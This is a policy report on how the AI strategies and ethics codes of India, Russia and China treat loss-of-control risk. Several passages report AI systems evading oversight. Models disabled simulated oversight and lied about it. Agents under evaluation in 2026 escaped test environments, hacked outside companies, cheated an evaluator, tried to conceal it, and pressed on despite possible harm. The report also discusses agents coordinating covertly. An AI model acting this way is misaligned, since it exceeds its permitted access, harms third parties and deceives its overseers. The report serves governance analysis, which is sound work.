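# Loss-of-control risk in the AI strategies and ethics codes of non-Western states

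## What loss of control means and how a policy document can address it

Loss-of-control risk is the danger that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the idea, which is about as old as computing. Governments discussed it together in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Their declaration listed issues of control among the risks of frontier AI, alongside misuse and cybersecurity threats.

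American and Chinese companies build most frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached), and much of the debate about controlling them concerns what the US and Chinese governments will do. But Russia, India, Brazil, the Gulf states and others have also produced AI strategies, ethics codes, bills and laws, and a few of their companies have published their own safety rules. An international agreement that extended beyond the United States and China would have to start from these documents. Such documents use the word "control" in several senses, so it takes some care to tell whether any of them address loss of control.

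### The definition

The account of loss of control with the widest government involvement comes from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research that grew out of the Bletchley summit. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), describes scenarios in which one or more such systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition ended its description slightly more loosely, with "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that wording.

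Some official definitions of loss of control are broader than the Safety Report's. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN General Assembly's new panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, similarly counts control as lost once people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Under both definitions, control is lost if the off switch works only some of the time. Under the Safety Report's, it is lost only when people cannot regain it, or can do so only at enormous cost. This report uses the stricter definition from here on, though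 a government may have the looser one in mind.

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would allow such a scenario. A system would need the capability to undermine control by hiding what it is doing from its overseers, planning and acting over long periods, and evading attempts to shut it down. It would also need a propensity to use that capability, and someone would have to deploy it in an environment that gave it the opportunity.

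Propensity is the least intuitive of these. A person could direct a system to escape control, out of malice or conviction, but the more common concern is misalignment, in which a system acts in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. In other laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

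A policy document from a country without a frontier laboratory can do most about the environment in which an AI operates. Bengio and colleagues break this environment down into how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid, a payments network), what access the AI has to the internet and to computing resources, and what it has permission to do. Even when a developer in California decides how a model is trained, a ministry, bank or hospital in any country can decide what to connect it to.

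People can also lose control without any system taking it from them. Bengio and colleagues separate active loss of control, in which systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. Their chapter on loss of control deals only with the active kind. The Singapore document is broader and includes deliberate human decisions to release highly autonomous systems, as well as a gradual process in which AI gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. Active and passive loss of control call for different rules. Requiring an official to review every benefits decision a computer makes does a good deal to stop a welfare office from giving up control, but it is much less effective against a system that can mislead the official.

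Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

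### Neighbouring risks

Misuse is the easiest to distinguish from loss of control. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam messages is in control of it, and the harm comes from how he uses it. Malfunction is harder to distinguish because Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary reliability failures. One of their examples of an ordinary failure is a legal brief that cites a nonexistent precedent. Such an error can do damage, but a lawyer who spots it can delete it, and the chatbot does nothing to prevent that.

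Job loss belongs to a different category again. Several studies in the Safety Report found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. If AI is the cause, it is doing there what employers want it to do. (Catastrophic risk, another phrase common in official texts, is a wider class: harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, from misuse or accident as well as from loss of control.)

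The meaning of "control" most likely to mislead a reader of national strategies is sovereign control, a state's control over the AI used on its territory. A government that requires its ministries to use only a model trained at home, on domestic servers, under domestic law gains a great deal of sovereign control, but no assurance that its engineers could stop the model if it worked against them. A home-built system from a less experienced team might be harder to stop than a foreign one. A strategy can therefore discuss control at length without addressing loss-of-control risk.

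### The incidents of 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) still failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but the judgement needed revising within six months.

Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got past the restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps and that the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Alspach (2026) writes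 in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI was evaluating two of its models, one unreleased, and that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

Other companies then made disclosures too. Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Those affected included a company whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target, a security vendor, and users of a public software repository. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which fits poorly with the February finding about long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own testing of a Claude model.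 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, which it used to take unauthorised actions.

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. A testing partner had mistakenly given the model internet access, according to Reuters in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News counted this as the third time within weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed an outside company's systems, in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

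The interpretation of these events is disputed. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the Safety Report, said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability law, which they say already exists and works.

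In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures. After a longer study it withdrew that reading and found two forms of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing the task even where this could cause harm. One model did stop when it realised that its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, and it still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. So Tucker and colleagues are right that ordinary precautions would have stopped the Anthropic cases, and the panel is right that the precautions were compensating for a problem in the models. A legislator does not have to choose between these views, because on either one somebody should answer for the test environment.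 The panel's view adds a reason to look at how companies train the models.

None of these incidents was loss of control in the strict sense, because people regained control. The panel presents the OpenAI case as a warning about one possible route to it. But the pattern, in which a model under evaluation gets out of its test environment and enters outside computer systems, is a good test case for a policy document. It has happened at more than one company, though in several of the 2026 incidents a mistake had left the environment open. It also harms people who had no part in the test and who may live in another country, so a state with no frontier laboratory has as much reason as any other to prepare a response.

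### The documents and the states

The documents in which governments and companies state their positions on AI vary widely in force. A national strategy sets out a government's aims and divides the work among its ministries. It can direct officials, but a private laboratory can usually ignore it. An ethics code contains principles that companies or agencies sign, or that a government urges them to follow. A signatory that breaks the code risks little more than embarrassment unless a regulator or a contract requires compliance. A bill has no force until a legislature passes it, and it may change a great deal before then, but it shows which duties lawmakers were willing to write down. Only a law can compel an unwilling company, and only if an authority has the staff and powers to enforce it.

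In a company framework, a developer promises to test its models for particular dangerous abilities and sets out what it will do if a model has them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into legal requirements. Outside the West, the clearest cases are G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea, both of which also reviewed the Safety Report.

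Official statements, such as speeches, joint declarations and forewords, commit a government politically at most, but they show what a minister chooses to stress. In a foreword to the Safety Report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, commends tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments, and ties AI safety for India and the Global South to inclusion, institutional readiness and fair access to computing power. The foreword does not mention loss of control by name, although the Indian government's list of AI risks includes it, so reading the foreword alone would give a misleading picture of India's position.

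"Non-Western" is a loose label. Here it covers Russia, India, Brazil, the Gulf states, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the members of the African Union, and occasionally others. These states share no outlook. Japan belongs to the G7, South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States, and many Brazilians would call their country Western. This report groups them because they are outside both China and the North American and European circle that dominates writing on AI safety. It discusses China only as a comparison, since China is one of the two powers that a wider agreement would have to extend beyond.

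Many of these governments have already encountered the strict definition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to the panel that advised on the Safety Report, including Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Russia, South Africa and Qatar are not on the published list, but it opens with the word "including" and so may be incomplete. Nominating an expert does not imply endorsement, since the panel gave only technical feedback and the Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. But if a nominating state's later strategy leaves the risk out, it is probably not because the government was unaware of it.

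### Four questions, and China's answers

Four questions make documents of such different kinds comparable.

1. Does the document name loss-of-control risk? General language about "safe" or "trustworthy" AI does not count.
2. What do its authors mean by it? They may have in mind systems that undermine control, people who cede it, or a state's grip on technology within its borders.
3. Whom does it bind to act? The answer may be a developer, a deployer, a ministry or nobody.
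4. Who can stop a system? Somebody needs both the authority to order a halt and the practical means to carry it out.

China's National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. The framework covers AI applications in all sectors. An earlier version had appeared the previous year.

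The new version names loss of control. The committee added a principle, absent from version 1.0, on trustworthy applications and, in China Daily's (2025) English wording, "preventing loss of control". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also identifies loss of control as a growing concern in the new version, along with the abuse of open-source models.

It is less clear what control means in China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory discussed the framework in a commentary for the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to China Daily, Wang described a move from simply preventing risks to ensuring that technology remains under human control, and said the framework guards national security, social stability and the long-term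 survival of humanity. The last concerns loss of control at its most severe, but national security and social stability are long-standing concerns of the Chinese state, and Sheehan and Singer note that the Communist Party is as focused as ever on information content. In its own announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator looks forward to a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem. "Controllable" could refer to preventing runaway agents or to limiting what chatbots tell the public. Wang's commentary favours the first reading, but it is one researcher's interpretation, even though the regulator published it.

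Sheehan and Singer describe the framework as a roadmap for standards and an account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand the risks and what to do about them. It carries weight because this committee is the country's most influential AI standards body, and companies can expect its standards to follow the roadmap. The framework itself does not bind developers, though a later mandatory standard, regulation or law could.

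The term "human control" also does not specify which human can stop a system: the engineer running the test, the company's management or a state official. Suppose a model under evaluation at a Chinese laboratory entered the systems of a hospital abroad. The principle of preventing loss of control would clearly cover the event, but it would take binding rules outside the framework to require the laboratory to tell the hospital or to let an official halt the testing.

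## Loss of control as a listed risk: India

Seven weeks after China's standards committee adopted its framework, the Indian government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which treat loss of control as a separate category of risk and include a short subsection on how to reduce it. The guidelines came from a committee that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set up in July 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee, and most of the other members were officials or policy specialists. They had more than 2,500 public submissions on an earlier draft to consider.

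The Guidelines have no legal force. The committee addressed its recommendations to ministries, regulators and companies, so the document falls between a national strategy and an ethics code. At the launch on 5 November 2025, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). Within a year of the launch, however, his minister was asking for a new law.

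### The fifth of six risks

The committee sorted AI risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. The entry for loss of control is a single line stating that it "could disrupt public order and safety". It is the only entry without examples, and the Guidelines' 28-term glossary does not define loss of control.

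"Public order" is a familiar phrase in Indian law. It is one of the grounds on which the constitution lets the state restrict speech, and state governments and their police are mainly responsible for maintaining it. The committee therefore described the harm in terms a home ministry would recognise, as a disturbance for the authorities to deal with. Loss of control in the strict sense would disturb public order, but so would an ordinary software failure, such as a traffic-management program failing at rush hour.

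The Guidelines open with a ten-point summary of India's approach. In the fourth point, on risk, the committee mentions malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. These are five of the six categories, in their usual order, and the missing one is loss of control. The committee gave no reason, and the omission may be an editing accident. But the same paragraph calls for a risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm, and in November 2025 there was little evidence of harm from loss of control.

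Later official accounts also left out loss of control. On 19 December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, described the Guidelines to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament. His examples of risk were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Someone who read only that statement, the ten-point overview or the minister's foreword to the International AI Safety Report would not learn that India lists the risk.

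### A person at the critical points

The subsection "Mitigating Loss of Control" is about half a page long. In it, the committee observes that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict. Its main remedy is to put a person at critical decision points, "where appropriate", able to review, override or add to a system's output before it does harm.

Some systems, such as the committee's example of high-speed algorithmic trading, act too fast for a person to approve each decision. For such cases it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. (On a stock exchange, a circuit breaker halts trading automatically once prices move by more than a set amount.) It also wants regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols, especially in critical sectors, so that systems stay "within defined bounds" and operators notice early when they do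 not.

These are sensible precautions against ordinary failure and passive loss of control. They offer less protection against a system that actively undermines oversight, since it could mislead the reviewer. The committee seems to have had ordinary failure in mind, since the glossary defines "human in the loop" as people taking part in training and deployment to improve "performance & reliability".

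Circuit breakers look more useful against an active threat because they respond to what a system does and don't require anyone to interpret what it says about itself. But they help only if the system cannot tamper with them, and models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. The committee did not specify that a system must be unable to tamper with its own circuit breaker or audit log. A regulator turning the subsection into a rule would need to add that requirement.

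The committee came closer to the strict definition seven pages earlier, in a passage on foresight. It warned that advanced AI systems might set up covert protocols or work together in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and cause "disruptive loss of control". Covert coordination is hard to detect because no single message or action need look suspicious. If an AI purchasing agent at one firm and an AI sales agent at another exchanged signals that their owners could not read, an employee checking either agent's orders might find nothing wrong.

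For this danger the committee prescribed monitoring standards, audit trails and people at critical decision points, much as it did for the other risks. Audit trails are the most promising of these, provided somebody can compare the records of all the agents involved. Companies would have to share their logs or open them to a regulator, and the committee did not discuss how. It used firmer language here than in the later subsection, writing that governance frameworks "must" have these safeguards, while most of them appear later as things that people "should" do or consider.

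The committee's reference list also includes a July 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on preparing for and responding to loss-of-control incidents. But the subsection is about prevention and early detection. It has no plan for the hours after the safeguards fail, and doesn't specify who would disconnect a system or which ministry would take charge.

### Innovation over restraint

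The committee adapted the document's seven guiding principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. One principle, "People First", is that humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible. Another, "Innovation over Restraint", is that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal.

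The qualification "other things being equal" matters because a known danger makes things unequal. But precautions against loss of control have to come before there is much evidence of harm. The committee advised regulators to focus on "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they deem them necessary. Under this advice, an Indian regulator in 2025 would have struggled to justify requiring developers to test whether a model could evade shutdown. The case is much easier to make after the incidents of 2026, in which AI systems broke into real companies.

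The committee relied mostly on voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. It acknowledged that these lack legal force and proposed incentives for adopting them, including government endorsements, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test new technology under relaxed rules. It argued that voluntary measures can adapt quickly and can supply evidence for binding rules later, and it expected regulators to make some of them compulsory as the industry matured. This is a reasonable way to develop rules on matters such as explaining loan decisions, but it is weaker for dealing with loss of control, because one careless developer can impose that risk on everyone else.

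The committee also concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws could deal with many of them. An annex backs this up by matching seven harms with the statutes that apply:

- sexually explicit AI-generated videos of children
- impersonation with deepfakes
- training on personal data without consent
- misleading advertisements for AI services
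- unauthorised use of copyrighted material
- manipulation of the securities market
- discrimination in hiring

The annex's examples do not include loss of control, though they are only illustrative, and the committee claimed only that existing laws covered many risks. Still, the committee concluded that no new law was necessary without working through the case of loss of control, where that conclusion is least obvious. It left open the possibility of new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities", and its action plan puts such laws in the long term.

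The first of the ten points contains a more basic limitation. The committee wrote that India's general approach is to regulate the applications of AI through each sector's regulators, rather than to regulate the underlying technology. The central bank supervises how banks use models, and the medical authorities supervise how hospitals use them. Nobody in this arrangement supervises how a developer trains a model or where it runs its tests, which is where the incidents of 2026 began.

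### The institutions and the incident database

To coordinate these regulators, the committee proposed an AI Governance Group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. Its members would come from the main regulators and several ministries, including those for home and external affairs, and a panel of technical experts would advise them. The group would study emerging risks, look for gaps in the law and issue guidelines. It could alert every relevant ministry to loss of control at once, which matters because no single sector is responsible for the problem, but the proposal gave it no power to issue orders to companies.

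The government set up such a body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, in April 2026, according to Nadkarni's August *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column for a professional association in privacy and AI governance.

India already had an AI Safety Institute when the committee reported, and the committee wanted it to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. With enough staff and computing power, the institute could check whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. But it would need the developer's cooperation, because the Guidelines give it no authority to demand access to a model or to block one.

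Loss of control is probably not among India's early priorities. Nadkarni reports that the government is supporting 13 projects on responsible AI in areas such as bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. Risk assessment could cover loss of control, but none of the other areas is mainly about it.

Of the committee's proposals, the national database of AI incidents could do the most to address loss-of-control risk. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a central system would draw on them. Organisations could report incidents confidentially and without fear of penalties. Aviation authorities have long offered pilots similar protections because they believe they learn more from frank reports of near misses than from issuing fines.

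It is unclear whether near misses would count as incidents, because the Guidelines define the term in two ways. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI system must have led to a specific harm. The glossary defines an incident as an event in which a system malfunctions or behaves unpredictably, "potentially causing harm". If an agent got out of its test environment and engineers stopped it before it damaged anything, only the glossary definition would clearly cover the event. Most evidence about loss of control so far consists of such events, so the glossary's definition would be the better choice for the government. The committee's action plan schedules preparations for the database in the short term and a working database in the medium term.

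### A change of wording in February

On 15 February 2026, a few days before India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, the government's Press Information Bureau issued a summary of the document, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The summary still listed loss of control as a risk, but it omitted the reference to public order and changed some of the language on human control.

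In November the committee wrote that humans should have "final control" over AI systems "as far as possible". In the February version, humans should retain "meaningful control" over them "wherever possible". Final control means having the last word, while meaningful control, a phrase familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, usually means having enough information and time to make a real decision. A clerk who approves 600 recommendations a day has the last word on all of them but can make a real decision about very few, so the February wording is arguably more demanding on this point.

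The Press Information Bureau also changed the recommendation. The committee had called on the government to require human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control "especially" in sensitive sectors. The Bureau wrote of "mandating" them "in sensitive and critical sectors". The verb is a little stronger but the scope is narrower, since "especially" had left room for rules elsewhere. The Bureau omitted the circuit breakers and the passage on covert coordination.

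None of this shows that the government changed its policy between November and February. The press office's research unit wrote the later text as a summary of the November document, which it cites, and may have paraphrased in a hurry without weighing each word. Lawyers drafting a bill would do better to start from the committee's version.

### The promise of a law

The government soon dropped its opposition to an AI law. Prasada had told the Rajya Sabha in his December statement that India did not need a law covering all sectors "at this stage". On 11 June 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, Prasada's senior minister, said in an interview that India did need one, because the world had changed so much since parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. Nadkarni (2026) observed in the July *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position.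 On 9 July Krishnan said that the ministry would begin consultations and drafting.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He called safety "the most important point", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), and spoke at some length about deepfakes. The paper would also cover skills and making sure AI left nobody behind. He wanted to combine technology and regulation, and thought industry should take primary responsibility for the risks. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) adds psychological risks to the list of subjects, and Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, mentions a "human-first approach".

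Vaishnaw went further at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change, though his June interview shows that his position had shifted several months earlier. He also called for human oversight across AI systems and their uses, and urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, but he proposed no specific obligations.

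The consultation paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption.

None of these accounts of what the paper would cover mentions loss of control. "Safety" or human oversight of all AI systems could include it, but the minister's own examples were deepfakes and cyberattacks, which are mostly misuse. The ministry delayed the paper because of developments at the frontier, and since deepfakes do not require the most advanced models, it presumably has another risk in mind. If the concern is encryption, that risk may be to the security of banks and government networks. The delay does not show that the ministry has decided to regulate loss of control, but it does give the ministry an opportunity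 to add the risk, which its own committee listed a year earlier.

### The argument over a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed calls to slow the development of the most capable models so that safety work could catch up. MeitY saw no reason for India to pause its own research. According to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026), the ministry reasoned that India is not at the frontier and that much of its work is on applications and models for domestic needs. The government has chosen 20 Indian models to support. The larger ones include two from the start-up Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training).

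Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) largely agreed that adopting AI and dealing with the consequences was the more immediate concern. In Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026), the head of Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, said that Indian companies would have five to ten years of work putting existing AI into use even if innovation stopped immediately.

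That estimate is an odd reason to oppose a slowdown. If Indian firms have up to a decade of work with existing models, a pause in frontier development would do them little harm during that time. It might even help, since the systems they installed would not become obsolete within months.

Some Indian commentators wanted their government to take the warnings more seriously. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, acknowledged that the laboratories might have selfish reasons for their warnings, but argued that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, proposed that India negotiate a temporary slowdown with the United States, China and any other country with frontier AI companies, and that the parties agree in advance when to review it. Under his proposal, independent evaluators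 would work inside the companies, with access to training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger more testing or a halt.

He cited the series of escapes from test environments in 2026 as evidence, but was sceptical of predictions of human extinction. He also addressed the objection that a pause would preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies over countries like India. He argued that India should ask for wider access to AI, public computing power and support for local languages in return.

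Mithun MK and MeitY disagree less than they seem to. MeitY argues against stopping India's own work, which he did not ask it to do. He complained that the Indian government had never publicly argued that other countries' most advanced projects might need to slow down. India's distance from the frontier is a good reason to keep building translation tools and medical applications, but it does not affect whether India would be safer if a laboratory in California took more time over its tests.

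### A foreign model in an Indian hospital

Suppose a model being evaluated in California escapes its test environment and enters the computer systems of a hospital in Pune. The Guidelines' passage on monitoring and testing, which is meant to keep AI systems within defined bounds, describes this failure quite well. But the committee addressed its advice to people who develop or deploy AI systems in India. A company that sells a chatbot there is deploying one, but it is doubtful that this brings its experiments in California within the advice, and the advice is not binding in any case. Human review at critical decision points would not help either, because the hospital never decided to use the model and has no output to review.

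The duty to report incidents falls most clearly on the organisations affected by them. In 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, issued directions that require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. In September 2026 sources at MeitY told Business Standard that these duties already covered incidents involving AI, and that the ministry was tightening the rules on how quickly organisations must report and what their reports must include.

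Reporting within six hours is fast, but it depends on the hospital noticing the intrusion. Mithun MK notes that Anthropic found three of its incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. The developer may well know before the victim does. Even if the hospital reports the intrusion, it may be unable to tell that the intruder was an AI model, or whose model it was. The Guidelines don't require the developer to supply that information. The developer could report to the incident database once it exists, which is a good reason to open the database to foreign companies.

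India has more power to impose consequences than the Guidelines alone suggest. The Information Technology Act applies to conduct abroad that involves a computer in India. Under the Act, anyone who enters a computer without the owner's permission may owe compensation, and commits a crime if they do so dishonestly or fraudulently. Dishonesty would be hard to prove when no human directed the individual steps, as in the OpenAI case. A claim for compensation looks more promising, but it would come after the harm, and a court would have to decide whether the model's entry counts as the company's own act.

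No Indian authority could make the laboratory stop the test. The AI Safety Institute could offer its expertise, and the foreign ministry could complain. MeitY has influence over access to the Indian market and has been willing to use it against large foreign companies. Nadkarni reports that the ministry asked WhatsApp in the summer of 2026 to hold back a new feature in India until it had finished consulting on it. MeitY could put similar pressure on an AI company's products, and a company with many Indian customers might then agree to report incidents or isolate its tests better. But any such agreement would come after the test, and the pressure would not work on a developer with no business in India.

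India can more easily control the target's own defences. In early June the Reserve Bank gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their protection against cyber risks from frontier AI. This did more to prepare India for the test case than anything in the Guidelines, because the firms had to comply and the order covered the systems that an escaped model might enter. Hospitals would benefit from the same requirement.

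A proposal to favour Indian models would help much less. The government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign companies' frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That would increase India's sovereign control and reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. It would also deny foreign models some of the access that customers give them, but a model could still break into the systems of a hospital that doesn't use it.

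India would have much more authority if the test took place in Bengaluru. MeitY and the police could question the engineers, and the courts would have jurisdiction over the company. But the committee also proposed sandboxes that would give developers of cutting-edge technology "reasonable legal immunities" if they published what they had tested, the guardrails they had applied and the risks they had observed. If a model escaped from a sandbox, its developer might claim immunity for the damage outside. Any law that creates such sandboxes should limit the immunity to what happens inside them.

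## General AI and self-improvement as matters for the state: Russia

In 2021, four years before the Indian committee listed loss of control, a group of Russian companies wrote a more specific version of the danger into an ethics code. The AI Alliance, an industry association whose founders include Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the internet company Yandex, launched the *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* that year. Clause 2.9 is headed "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems). Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then does the same. It features in many accounts of loss of control because people could end up overseeing a system far more capable than the one they had tested.

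The Alliance raised these issues early, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed and two years before the Bletchley summit. Like most AI ethics codes of the time, most of its code deals with privacy, bias and transparency.

### From self-improvement to general AI

Two sentences follow the heading of clause 2.9, and neither mentions self-improvement. The first encourages signatories to work together on identifying and verifying ways of creating universal or "strong" AI, and on preventing the threats it may pose. Both terms refer to general AI, which can do most intellectual tasks a person can. The second sentence puts the use of strong AI "under the control of the state".

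The most likely explanation for the gap is that the drafters thought of general AI and self-improvement as the same thing. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and many writers since have assumed that the two will arrive together. But a system could have one without the other. A system that only tunes the training of other models might speed up the creation of its own successor without being able to draft a contract or diagnose an illness. It would fit the heading of clause 2.9 but fall outside the text. The text would cover a general assistant that its developer kept well away from any training code, but the heading would not fit it.

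The gap also affects when the state gets involved. Self-improvement happens during development, but clause 2.9 gives the state control over a system's use. If a company let a model rewrite its own training code over a weekend, the state would have no role under the clause until somebody used the result, and by then the self-improvement named in the heading would be over. Only the clause's first sentence applies before that point, and it just encourages companies to cooperate.

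The clause also does not specify what state control would involve. It could mean licensing, inspection, state ownership or on-site supervision by an official. Any of these would settle which institution decides who may use strong AI, increase sovereign control and give somebody the authority to order a halt, but the clause does not cover the practical means of carrying one out.

The case for state control is still reasonable, because a company that fears losing to a rival may take risks that a government would not. A similar concern underlies the code's fifth principle, which places the interests of developing AI above those of competition. Under this principle, developers are supposed to tell one another about critical vulnerabilities. The argument for state control is weaker if the government also sees itself as being in a race, as the Russian government does.

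### The version for foreigners

The Alliance also publishes an international version of the code, the *AI Ethics Code*, without the references to Russian legislation and national priorities. In clause 2.9, "so-called universal ('general')" AI replaces "strong" AI, and the state now controls "issues concerning the use" of it. The code was originally a Russian document, so some of these differences may come from translation.

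The new wording on use is vaguer. It could cover the decision to permit a system at all, which would be an improvement, or it could require only that a government hold meetings on the subject. The meaning of "the state" has changed more, although the words are the same. The phrase plainly refers to Russia in the 2021 text, but in a code for signatories anywhere it presumably refers to each signatory's own government. If a company in Kampala used a general model trained in Moscow, the Ugandan authorities would control how the company used it, but the clause would give them no say over how the Moscow laboratory had trained it.

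The international text also has a blank for the name of the organisation that runs the code's commission. It is a template, so a country or association adopting it would have to choose that organisation.

### A voluntary code for civilian systems

Joining the code is voluntary, and those who join agree to follow recommendations. Under the 2021 text, accession "may be taken into account" when an organisation seeks support measures, so signing might help a developer applying for a grant. The text lists no penalty for breaking the code.

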